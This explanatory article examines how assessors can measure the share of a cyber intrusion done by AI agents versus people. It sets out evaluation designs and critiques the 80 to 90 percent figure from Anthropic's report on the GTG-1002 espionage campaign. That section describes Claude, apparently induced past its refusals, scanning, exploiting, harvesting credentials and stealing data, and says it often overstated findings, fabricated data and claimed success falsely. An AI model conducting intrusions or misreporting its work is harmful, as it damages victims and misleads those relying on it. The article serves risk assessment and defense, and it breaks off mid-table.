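# Measuring how much of a cyber intrusion AI carries out and how much people do

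## What it means to divide an intrusion between people and AI

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorized entry into a computer network, usually to steal information, spy over a longer period, or do damage. It involves several different jobs: choosing a victim, finding out what computers the victim runs, getting into one of them, working from there toward the machine that holds the valuable files, and taking the files. For most of the history of computing, people did these jobs with the help of ordinary software. AI models can now do much of this work. The division of labor in an intrusion is which jobs AI did and which people did. To describe it, an assessor needs a fixed list of the jobs and a few terms.

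### The phases of an intrusion

Security researchers already have such lists. The defense company Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages, and Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used it at Google DeepMind to organize tests of AI models. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains a finer one, called ATT&CK, which sorts what attackers do into 15 tactics, each of them a goal such as getting into the network or stealing passwords. Under those 15 headings MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes to the October release, count 227 techniques, some of them new entries for methods that rely on AI. That is far more detail than a record of who did what can use. Five phases are enough:

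1. Preparation and target selection: the attacker decides whom to attack and for what, and gets hold of the accounts, servers and software that the operation needs.
2. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target, such as which systems it runs and which of them look weak.
3. Initial access: the attacker gets into the network for the first time and controls at least one computer or account there.
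4. Movement inside the network: the attacker goes from that first computer to others, learning the layout and gaining wider permissions, until the valuable data are within reach.
5. Data collection and removal: the attacker finds the files that matter, gathers them and sends them out.

Movement inside the network covers most of MITRE's tactics, including those for staying hidden and keeping a foothold. An attack meant to destroy systems would end differently, with the tactic ATT&CK calls "impact". Neither of the two older lists has a separate heading for choosing a target. But somebody always makes that choice, and a list that omits it will make an operation look more automatic than it was. The phases do not run strictly in order, because an attacker who reaches a new part of the network usually has to do some reconnaissance again.

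### Agents, operators and cyber ranges

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it choose and carry out actions with tools, in a loop, toward a goal. The model issues a command, reads the result, decides on the next command, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. The scaffold matters a good deal to any measurement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside testers have reportedly used scaffolds to bring out greater cyber abilities in some models than pre-release tests had found.

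The operator is the person who directs an agent, in a real operation or in a test. Bengio and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition of an AI agent. That condition doesn't suit measurement, because the amount of oversight is what the assessor wants to find out. A system that stops every ten minutes for its operator's approval therefore still counts as an agent here.

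Researchers test agents in two main settings. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent is scored on whether it finds a short piece of text hidden on a vulnerable server. A cyber range is a larger, isolated simulated network in which the agent can attempt something like a whole attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, moved toward ranges. Most capture-the-flag challenges have a few machines that can all reach one another and hardly any false leads. A company's network has separate segments and many machines of no interest, and an attacker has to explore it patiently. Ghanem remarks that much of this exploration is too boring to include in a human competition, though it is probably where people and models differ in interesting ways.

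### Capability, uplift and autonomy

In an invented example, an attacker wants the customer records that a freight company keeps on a server deep inside its network. An assessor could ask three different questions about AI and this attack, and people often confuse them.

One question, about capability, is whether AI can do a given step at all. To find out, the assessor builds a range that resembles the freight company's network, places an agent on an office computer, and sees whether it reaches the records server. The answer is specific to the model, scaffold, budget and starting point tested.

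Uplift is the improvement in a person's results when they have AI help. Here the assessor needs people. Some of them attempt the freight company's network with AI, others attempt it without, and the uplift is the difference:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The same subtraction works for time taken. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that trials of this kind measure the joint performance of person and AI. A large uplift therefore doesn't show that the AI could have managed any phase by itself.

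Autonomy is how much of an attack gets done without a person. The assessor lets the attack run and records everything people contribute after it starts, from choosing between two routes to restarting a frozen program. Researchers grade the result in levels of autonomy, based on what people did and when.

The answers can differ for the same attack. Suppose the freight company's attacker is an expert who asks a chatbot for a small program that she could have written herself in an hour. The AI is capable of writing the program. The uplift is the hour it saves her, since her chance of success does not change. The AI has almost no autonomy, because she decides what to ask for and uses the program herself.

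Two studies from the research institute RAND measured the difference. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial for AISI with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI models. On the easiest of three attack chains, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Most of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, which solved each of them in under an hour. The operator's prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge,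 and the operator intervened only to get around hung processes.

The trial found little uplift, but the test of autonomy on the same tasks found nearly complete success. Part of the gap comes from the models. The trial's participants had chatbots from 2025, while the agent ran on models from 2026, so the comparison changes both the model and how it is used, and neither study separates the two effects. Together, the studies do show how uplift depends on autonomy at the extreme. When an agent can do everything from a plain request, a novice who installs it succeeds as often as the agent does, and almost all of that success is uplift, while an expert who would have succeeded anyway only saves time.

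*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, bases its cyber tests on the distinction between uplift and autonomy, which its first edition (2025) had already drawn. In the uplift scenario, a person attacks with AI as a collaborator, which makes existing attackers more efficient and lets less skilled people join them. In the autonomy scenario, AI carries out the attack from reconnaissance to the final objective. The concern there is scale, because many attacks can run at once if each needs little human attention. Rodriguez and colleagues divide uplift further, into new skills for the attacker ("capability uplift") and more or faster attacks from the same attacker ("throughput uplift").

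The scenarios are clear, but the measurement of uplift is less so. Liu and colleagues have agents solve capture-the-flag challenges alone and treat the scores as a proxy for the help a person would get. Because no person takes part, the test measures the model's capability, and a user may benefit from only part of it. In the RAND trial, the model refused requests from half of the participants with AI access. A novice may also not know what to ask for.

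### One break-in, three divisions of labor

Suppose the freight company has lost its customer records. The table shows three ways people and AI could have shared the work.

| Phase | AI as adviser | AI and operator share the work | AI does nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and target selection | Person | Person | Person names the company; agent sets up what it needs |
| Reconnaissance | Person, who asks a chatbot to explain what she finds | Agent gathers the information; person chooses the way in | Agent |
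| Initial access | Person, with code from a chatbot | Person | Agent |
| Movement inside the network | Person | Agent, which waits for approval before each new computer | Agent |
| Data collection and removal | Person; chatbot helps to sort the files | Agent gathers the files; person decides what leaves | Agent |

The company suffers the same loss in all three cases, and "AI was used in the attack" is true of each, but they differ in who could have carried them out. With AI as adviser, the attacker must be able to work through a network by hand. When the work is shared, the attacker must be able to get in, judge an agent's proposals, and stay at the desk for as long as the agent runs. In the third arrangement, the attacker needs little more than a motive and a working agent. The 2025 espionage campaign in which AI reportedly did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at critical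 decisions, would fall somewhere between the last two columns.

Testers can deliberately set up similar arrangements. Ghanem describes a person who works on a challenge and asks a model questions along the way, a person who gives an agent hints between its actions, and an agent that gets only a standard prompt to continue as it thinks best. Capturing the same flag is a very different finding under the first arrangement than under the last.

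### Why assessors want the answer phase by phase

A test that reports only success or failure leaves out most of this detail. Ghanem calls the capture-the-flag score "very kind of binary" and recommends checkpoints to show how far the agent got.

Scoring an AI only on whether it completes an intrusion hides how much of the work it did. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on "The Last Ones", a range AISI built to simulate a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Each step is one scored milestone, and a phase may contain many. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never completed it and averaged 16. By success or failure alone, Opus 4.6 scores zero, the same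 as a model that could not take the first step, even though it would on average have done half the steps for an attacker.

Where AI agents fail also affects which skills people must supply. In a scenario that Liu and colleagues built from two networks, one behind the other, some of the best models available in January 2026 got into the first computer but stalled when moving to the next internal target. An operator who wanted to finish that attack would have needed skill at movement inside a network. If the agents had failed to get in at all, the attack would have needed skill at initial access, quite possibly from a different person. Mythos Preview's complete runs a few months later show how fast a particular gap can close, though the two test networks were different.

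Even when a model fully succeeds in a test, it may leave whole phases of an intrusion to people. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview and gave it access to the network, so the test does not show who would have chosen the target or found the way in. The range also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. The test therefore does not show whether the model could have avoided detection on its own or would have needed an experienced operator.

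It also matters which phase people still have to carry out. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that have traditionally taken attackers the most time, effort or knowledge, and they argue that AI changes the danger most where it makes those stages easy. If the freight company's attacker can hand over four phases but the fifth still takes a rare specialist, the number of people able to carry out the attack has barely changed, even if the AI's share is high. That number could grow a great deal if AI takes over the specialist's phase instead, even if people still do most of the work. Results by stage can also show where AI helps people most. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, the uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions of each chain, which the researchers interpreted as help with getting started more than as a boost to every later task.

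A table of phases can still be too coarse to show everything people do. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, people set the strategy, break complex operations into manageable pieces, and step in when the AI makes errors, even when AI handles the technical tasks. All of this can happen within a phase that an assessor would otherwise attribute to the agent. The operator who cleared the hung processes in the RAND test contributed no security skill, but that work belongs in the record too, because a process that stays hung may end the run.

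## The 2025 espionage campaign and its 80 to 90 percent figure

The best-known figure for how much of a real attack AI carried out comes from Anthropic, which found the attack in its own product's records. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity in accounts that used Claude Code. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organizations. Anthropic published its full account that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002.

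GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, told Congress a month later that most of the attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

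The attackers ran Claude Code inside their own scaffold, which Anthropic calls a framework. The scaffold assigned tasks to several instances of Claude, tracked each attack's progress, and moved attacks from one phase to the next. For the technical work, Claude mostly used ordinary security-testing tools that anyone can download.

### What Claude did and what people did

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, with the search for weaknesses and the keeping of records as phases of their own.

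1. Campaign initialization and target selection. This phase belonged to people. They chose the organizations, entered them as targets, and got Claude to take part although Anthropic had trained it to refuse such work. Anthropic describes Claude's direct involvement as minimal.
2. Reconnaissance and attack surface mapping. Claude listed the systems of several targets at once, keeping what it learned about each one separate, and looked for weak points. In one of the few successful intrusions it also mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable systems. People started the work and read the results.
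3. Vulnerability discovery and validation. Claude tested the weak points, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the code would work, and wrote up its findings for the operator. The operator approved the break-in, and Claude then carried it out.
4. Credential harvesting and lateral movement, that is, collecting passwords and other login details and using them to reach more computers. Claude gathered the login details, tried them on one system after another, and worked out how much access each one gave. People reviewed what it had collected and authorized access to particularly sensitive systems.
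5. Data collection and intelligence extraction. Anthropic found the most extensive autonomy here. At one technology company Claude searched the databases, extracted data, identified the proprietary information, and sorted it by its value as intelligence. A person looked at the result and approved the final selection for removal.
6. Documentation and handoff. Claude kept written records through all the phases, so that operators could resume after an interruption or take over from one another. Anthropic lists no human task here. It has evidence, however, that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term operations, and the six phases do not cover what those teams did.

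Three of the human contributions were decision gates, where the agent stops until a person approves the next move. People approved the change from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen login details to move through the network, and the final scope of the data removal. Anthropic's web summary, which has the same title as the full report, gives "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" without listing them. The two counts are compatible because the higher one could include decisions that aren't approvals, such as choosing a target, and an attack that reached several sensitive systems might have needed several authorizations.

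"Campaign" in that phrase probably means the attack on a single target, because Anthropic writes that operators began campaigns by entering a target. Thirty attacks would then have needed 120 to 180 decisions if all had run to the end. Most failed, so the real number was probably lower. Even 180 decisions would be very few for an operation in which Claude handled thousands of requests at the peak of the activity.

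Much of the work can still depend on a small number of human decisions. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the first of these in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Claude listed what it had found on a target and did not test those systems until a person had reviewed the list. CyberScoop counted at least four places in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to work.

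Graham told Congress that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at such points. The case does not quite establish that, because a gate shows only that a person gave approval, and the agent might have done just as well without it. GTG-1002 may have kept a person involved to control the moves most likely to expose it, or because it had learned that Claude's reports needed checking. Only the second reason implies a limit on what the AI could do.

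### Where the figure comes from

In the full report, Anthropic writes that AI carried out "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently" and estimates the human operators' engagement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". It bases the first figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but publishes no formula, count of actions or list of what it treated as tactical, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. The range may well be an expert's judgment after reading the logs.

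The evidence supports the weaker claim that Claude worked as an agent rather than as a chatbot that a person consulted. At the peak, requests came at several per second, too fast for a person to have typed each one. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than writing explanations for somebody to read. Neither observation is enough to calculate a percentage. Speed alone doesn't distinguish AI from conventional software, since a simple script can also send requests faster than a person can. The web summary first put the rate at thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected this a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

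A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic, by its own account, could see only the use of Claude. A share needs two quantities:

AI share = AI's work ÷ (AI's work + people's work)

The logs record Claude's work in detail, but they record people's work only where somebody gave Claude an instruction or an answer. If an operator spent an hour repairing a server, or arguing with a superior about which company to attack next, there would be only a gap in the logs. Any unrecorded human work makes the AI share look larger than it was. Some AI work may be missing too. The security company Irregular points out in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that attackers can spread an operation over several AI providers, each of which sees only a fragment. If GTG-1002 also used another company's model, the absence of that model's work makes the AI share look smaller than it was.

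Anthropic's two estimates add up to 100 percent, but one is a share of tactical work and the other a share of total effort. If people had only supervisory roles, as Anthropic writes, it's unclear who did the remaining 10 to 20 percent of the tactical work. According to Graham's written testimony, the remainder consisted of tasks in which operators directed Claude and reviewed its output. This counts directing and reviewing as tasks alongside the technical ones. The percentage then depends on how finely one divides the work, because a scan of a hundred computers could count as one task or a hundred.

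The unit has kept changing as people repeated the number.

| What the 80 to 90 percent is a share of | Source | What an assessor would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| "tactical work" | Anthropic, full report | Technical actions during the attacks |
| "the campaign" | Anthropic, web summary | Unclear; perhaps everything from target selection on |
| Work that "previously required humans" | Graham's spoken testimony, House Committee on Homeland Security | Hours that people would have needed without AI |
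| "campaign tasks" | Graham's written testimony, House Committee on Homeland Security | Tasks, whatever their size |
| "the effort involved in an intrusion" | Bengio and colleagues | All the work on one intrusion |

These quantities could differ widely for the same attack. If Claude ran a thousand quick scans while an operator spent two days deciding which results to pursue, Claude would have done nearly all the actions but perhaps a small part of the effort. An assessor who finds the figure in a secondary source should check the full report's wording, "tactical work", which is the narrowest of the five and the closest to what Anthropic could observe.

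Graham also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, and Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken about ten people. If the operator did as much work as each member of that team, the AI share is 10/11, or about 91 percent, just above the published range. Graham introduced the 80 to 90 percent figure as an example of the ten-person estimate, so the two numbers probably come from the same reading of the same logs, and their agreement is only weak confirmation.

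### Human work that the figure leaves out

Anthropic describes target selection as strategic, so it falls outside tactical work. Entering a target's name took an operator little effort, but choosing the target may have drawn on an intelligence service's work, which would not appear in Claude's logs.

Building the scaffold was a much larger job. Klein called it the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". According to CyberScoop, the scaffold handled scripting and server setup, and people also had to connect Claude to outside tools, which takes coding skill and planning. Irregular also concludes that the attackers put their effort into this layer rather than into new malware. It seems unlikely that this work and all the approvals could fit into 10 to 20 percent of the total effort, so the estimate probably covers only the period after the scaffold was running.

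One reason to leave out the work of building the scaffold is that counting it makes the AI share depend on the size of the campaign. People build a scaffold once and can then use it against many targets, so the building work per target falls with each attack. If GTG-1002 had attacked 300 organizations with the same scaffold, people's share of the total effort would have been smaller, though Claude would have been no more capable. But a figure that excludes this work doesn't reflect later changes in how much skill it requires. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that publicly available agent frameworks now reproduce much of the same scaffolding for anyone who downloads them, so work that took skilled people in 2025 may no longer be much of an obstacle.

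The third omission is the work of checking Claude's results. Anthropic writes that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed. People therefore had to check its results before using them, and Irregular judges that this slowed the campaign.

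It is unclear how much time the operators spent checking Claude's work. In one of Anthropic's two examples, which runs from scanning to the first moves inside a network, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, the extraction of a database, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Calculating the AI share from times like these would give yet another figure. In both examples the operator only reviews Claude's findings and approves the next move, yet Anthropic also writes that Claude's errors required "careful validation of all claimed results". Ten minutes is too short to carefully validate several hours of findings. Either the operators checked less thoroughly than that, or they did the checking at other times and the examples omit it.

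False results also affect the AI's side of the calculation. When Claude tried an invented password on twenty systems, it took twenty actions and made no progress. A count of actions would credit all twenty to the AI and one to the person who noticed the mistake. Most of the targets withstood the attack, but Claude's work on them presumably still counts toward the 80 to 90 percent.

### Objections to the figure and Anthropic's answers

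Many security specialists rejected the idea that the attack was autonomous. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, called it "a hybrid model", in which the AI coordinated the work while people directed it and supervised the critical decisions. In *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, Paganini (2025) also calls the attack hybrid, because people set the objectives and made the strategic decisions. Paganini wrongly describes the case as a simulation with an AI trained for attacks, but people did set the objectives in the real campaign.

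Anthropic concedes most of this. Klein said that the need for an operator was "why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic". The disagreement is largely about wording, and Anthropic's choice of words contributed to it. The full report contains both the phrase "largely executed without human intervention" and a list of human approvals, so someone who reads only the phrase will imagine a different attack from the one described in the six phases. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still held that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end, even though they cited this case.

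Mitrokotsa also found the figure itself hard to believe. She argued that AI still has difficulty linking complex phases of an attack without human validation, and Claude's invented login details fit that pattern. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many parts of the account plausible but the autonomy probably overstated. It is reasonable to doubt that attackers would get better results from Claude than everyone else does, but Anthropic's account doesn't require that they did. Claude made the familiar mistakes, people corrected them, and a few attacks out of about thirty succeeded. An agent can do most of the work in an operation and do much of it badly, so these doubts are a stronger objection to a claim that Claude was reliable than to the 80 to 90 percent figure, which measures how much of the work it did.

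Others asked what AI had added. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. Her point matters for measuring the AI share because when Claude starts an ordinary network scanner, the scanner does the scanning. Anyone who attributes that work to AI should say so, since an operator who started the same scanner by hand would also have left most of the labor to software.

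Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary, and Graham testified that the attack techniques were not fundamentally new. The company says the novelty was in how the scaffold and Claude combined them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, took the same view in Live Science, saying that the attacks were trivial but that the AI largely coordinated them itself.

Seven months later, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and classified their activity by ATT&CK technique. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had. The median account used 16 techniques, but dozens of accounts rated as medium risk had profiles comparable to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 still received the highest possible risk score, 100,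 which the researchers attribute to its use of an agent to link the techniques together. ATT&CK had no entry for that kind of coordination. The comparison shows that a list of an attacker's techniques may not show whether a person or an AI carried them out. The risk score is weaker evidence because Anthropic designed it and the AI's contribution is one of its three components, so a high score partly restates the company's original judgment.

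The most persistent complaint was that nobody could check the account. Reports on attacks usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that let other organizations search their own systems for the same attacker. Anthropic published none. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security consultant known as Kostas T, who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", and an offensive security specialist, djnn, who listed the missing details and concluded that little in the report was verifiable. It also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun's charge is about the company's motives and doesn't show whether the figure is right, but it is a reason to want outside confirmation.

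Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with whom it has agreements. Graham told Congress the same and said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers the concern that defenders got no help, at least for the recipients, but it does not help the public verify Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry for the campaign that lists many techniques, but they come from Anthropic's report, so the entry adds no independent evidence.

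Indicators could confirm that the intrusions took place and lead investigators to more victims, but they would settle less than the critics suggest, because an internet address does not show whether a person or an agent chose the next move. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity published in October 2025 on another group with suspected links to China. Anthropic could observe the AI closely but had a poor view of the people. Volexity provided indicators but had to infer the use of language models from signs such as the campaign's tempo and some nonsensical decisions, and it cautioned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

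Easterly's list of missing facts is closer to what someone would need to assess the AI share. It includes how the chains of agents operated, where the model invented results, how often people had to intervene, and how reliable the output was. She suggested that prompts, code samples and records of failures would help. Anthropic has since changed its practice on indicators. Martin (2026) observed in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company's September 2026 report on later operations includes some that security teams can use. But Anthropic has not published the indicators for GTG-1002 or the count behind the 80 to 90 percent figure.

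## Choosing which phases people do and which the agent does

Anthropic had to work out the division of labor in GTG-1002's campaign afterward, from logs that showed mainly Claude's side. An assessor running a test can instead decide beforehand who does each job, record this in an allocation table, and keep to it. She can then move one job from the agent to a person and see what changes. The table deserves some care, because a test can't show whether the agent could have done a job she assigned to a person.

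### The allocation table

The rows are the five phases. The columns divide the work within each phase to show a person's part in it. A suitable set of columns comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. It distinguishes four kinds of work: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree.

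In the attack on the freight company, listing the computers on the network is gathering information, working out which of them look weak is analysis, choosing one to break into is a decision, and breaking in is an action. A scan fits two of these categories, because it is an action taken only to gather information. The table below counts anything the attacker does to learn something as gathering, and uses "acting" to mean changing something on the target's systems or the attacker's own. Its example is the earlier arrangement in which AI and the operator shared the work.

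| Phase | Gathering information | Analyzing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and target selection | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Reconnaissance | Agent | Agent | Person chooses the way in | None |
| Initial access | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Movement inside the network | Agent | Agent | Agent proposes each new computer; person approves | Agent |
| Data collection and removal | Agent | Agent | Person decides what leaves | Agent |

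The agent takes part in three of the five phases but makes no decision alone, which was hard to see when each phase had only one cell. Most of the human contributions that Anthropic listed for GTG-1002 would also fall in the "deciding" column. The agent has eight of the 19 filled cells, or 42 percent, but this is not its share of the work, because a cell may represent anything from a minute's work to a week's.

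Before the first run, the assessor also writes down what ends each phase, what gets handed to whoever does the next phase, and what the person may do in the cells marked "person". Without these rules, an operator who was only supposed to choose the way in may redo the agent's analysis.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) instead places whole systems on a single scale, adapted from the car industry's self-driving levels, from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (autonomous). The scale is useful for comparing products, but the arrangement above has no obvious place on it, because the operator breaks in by hand and the agent then moves through the network needing only her approval.

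The four columns have critics in their own field. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions diverge from real-life observations. This is a good reason not to use the table to predict how well an operator will do, but the table can still serve as a plan if the assessor checks afterwards whether people kept to it. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a person who chooses among three weak points that an agent has ranked makes a narrower decision than one who has read the scan herself, even though the table would list "person" for the decision in both cases.

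### The agent does everything

The simplest design gives the agent every part of the intrusion except the choice of target. The assessor supplies the goal and the starting point, then does not intervene. Researchers mostly build systems for this arrangement. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers 47 offensive systems, which cluster at Level 3 of its autonomy scale and largely operate without human approval. The 35 defensive systems it covers are mostly at lower levels.

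A success shows that the agent can carry out those phases from that starting point and within that budget, but a failure is less informative because the later phases go untested. Suppose the agent's success rates in the five phases, counting only the runs that reach each phase, are 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. (These figures are invented, like all the success rates for the freight company in this section.) Out of 100 runs, about 90 get past preparation, 45 past reconnaissance, 41 past initial access and 32 past movement inside the network, and 31 finish. If reconnaissance succeeded one time in twenty instead of one time in two, only about three runs would reach the last phase, and the assessor would have almost no evidence about the agent's ability to collect data.

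This design also doesn't show how much help a failed run needed. The agent might have needed one hint to succeed, or a week of expert work. But running the agent alone takes up nobody's time while it runs, so this design costs the least per run and makes sense as the first test in nearly every case. The other designs then use its results as their baseline.

### People do the early phases and hand over

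An assessor can observe the later phases more often by having experts do the early ones and starting the agent from where they finish. The experts only have to do this once, because the assessor can save a copy of the range in that state and reuse it across runs, which keeps the cost moderate. This design is worth using when the agent rarely gets far by itself, or when the attackers of interest would already have access, for example because they bought it.

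In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to every stage of an attack on web applications except the first, information collection, which they left to a fixed set of tools. They built 12 vulnerable scenarios and tested nine language models on each remaining stage, each time giving the model the experts' output from the stage before. The average scores were 0.29 for finding candidate weaknesses, 0.55 for discarding the ones that did not apply, 0.25 for ranking the rest, and 0.26 for writing an exploit that worked. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the method still works. Multiplying the four scores would not give the chance of a complete attack, because the first two measure how far the model's list overlapped with the experts' list, while the last is the fraction of exploits that succeeded.

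Success rates can be multiplied. If the agent has to pass every milestone in order, its chance of finishing is

P(finish) = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given all before it)

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this "milestone method", which Phuong and colleagues had proposed earlier that year, on ten multi-step tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. It compared 100 complete runs of each task with 100 runs from each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent had passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate, and the real success rate fell outside the 97.5 percent confidence interval for only one task. When any correct final answer counted, the real rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently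 too low.

The estimates were too low because agents can solve a task by a route that the milestones don't cover. Intrusions have many such routes. For example, an agent that finds a working administrator password may be able to skip most of the movement inside the network. The product is therefore an estimate for one route, and an assessor who reports it as the agent's overall chance of success will usually understate the danger.

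A record of nothing but failures is also easy to overinterpret. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and an agent that has failed ten times from a prepared state at each. If a failed attempt always sends the attacker back to the beginning, an assessor can claim with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the attacker keeps all progress, the same forty failures support that claim for only 10 attempts. Real intruders often keep their progress, since a foothold in a network usually survives a failed attempt to go further.

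### The agent works and people only approve

In this design, the agent gathers and analyzes information, proposes each important move, and carries it out once a person approves. At each decision gate, the person may only answer yes or no, because an operator who replies "no, try the mail server" is making part of the decision. An assessor who wants to allow such replies should record the decision as shared.

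The runs show how many approvals a whole attack takes, how often the person refuses, and how long she has to be available. The assessor can use these numbers to estimate how many agents one person could supervise. If an agent asks for approval every 30 minutes and each answer takes three minutes, one operator could in principle supervise ten agents, though this would take all her time.

The runs do not show whether the approvals helped, which is also unclear for the gates in GTG-1002. To find out, the assessor needs a second set of runs in which software approves every proposal. If the agent finishes equally often, the person added control over the attack but no ability. On a range, the assessor can also check whether a refusal was right by letting the refused proposal go ahead in a copy of the run, which would be reckless on a real network.

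This costs much more than a solo test because someone has to be on hand throughout, even though they are idle most of the time. It is worth paying for when the assessor wants to reproduce a reported attack that had such gates, or to find out whether approving takes skill by putting novices at the gates in some runs and experts in others.

### People step in when the agent is stuck

An agent that never finishes alone may still be close to finishing. In this design the agent is assigned every cell at the start, and an expert helps only when it stops making progress. The assessor needs a fixed definition of "stuck", such as fifty actions without completing another step, and a fixed order of help that starts with the smallest hint. Otherwise an impatient expert will help in runs that a patient one would have left alone, and the results will depend on the expert's patience as well as the agent's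 ability.

The design is good at finding out what kind of help is missing. It also uncovers later obstacles that a solo run would never have reached. But it cannot give the agent's success rate without help, and attempts to calculate that rate from the amount of help have gone badly. Højmark and colleagues examined one such attempt, the "expert best-of-N" method. At each step the model produces several possible next actions, sorted by how probable the model finds them, and an expert goes down the list and picks the first that looks useful. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

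1 ÷ (i × (i + 1))

Even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion, the factor is 1/2. On a task with ten steps where the first suggestion is right every time, the method estimates a success probability of 1/1024, or about 0.1 percent, for an agent that needed no help. In the experiments, the estimates were consistently too low and had little correlation with the agents' real success rates. Reporting the help itself is better than converting it into a probability.

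This design takes a lot of expert time because an expert has to watch each run and understand it well enough to help. It is mainly worth using when the agent succeeds rarely or never on its own, because a score of 0 out of 20 could come from an agent that is far from succeeding or from one that will succeed after a small improvement.

### Switching one phase from agent to expert

The last design compares the success rate when the agent does every phase with the success rate when an expert does one phase and the agent does the rest. The difference shows how much that phase limited the agent.

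With the figures from before, the agent alone succeeds in

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.31

or 31 percent of runs. Reconnaissance, the second phase, is the weakest. If an expert who succeeds 95 percent of the time does it instead, the calculation becomes

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.58

and overall success rises to 58 percent. The same expert would have made much less difference elsewhere.

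| Phase that the expert does (invented figures) | Overall success |
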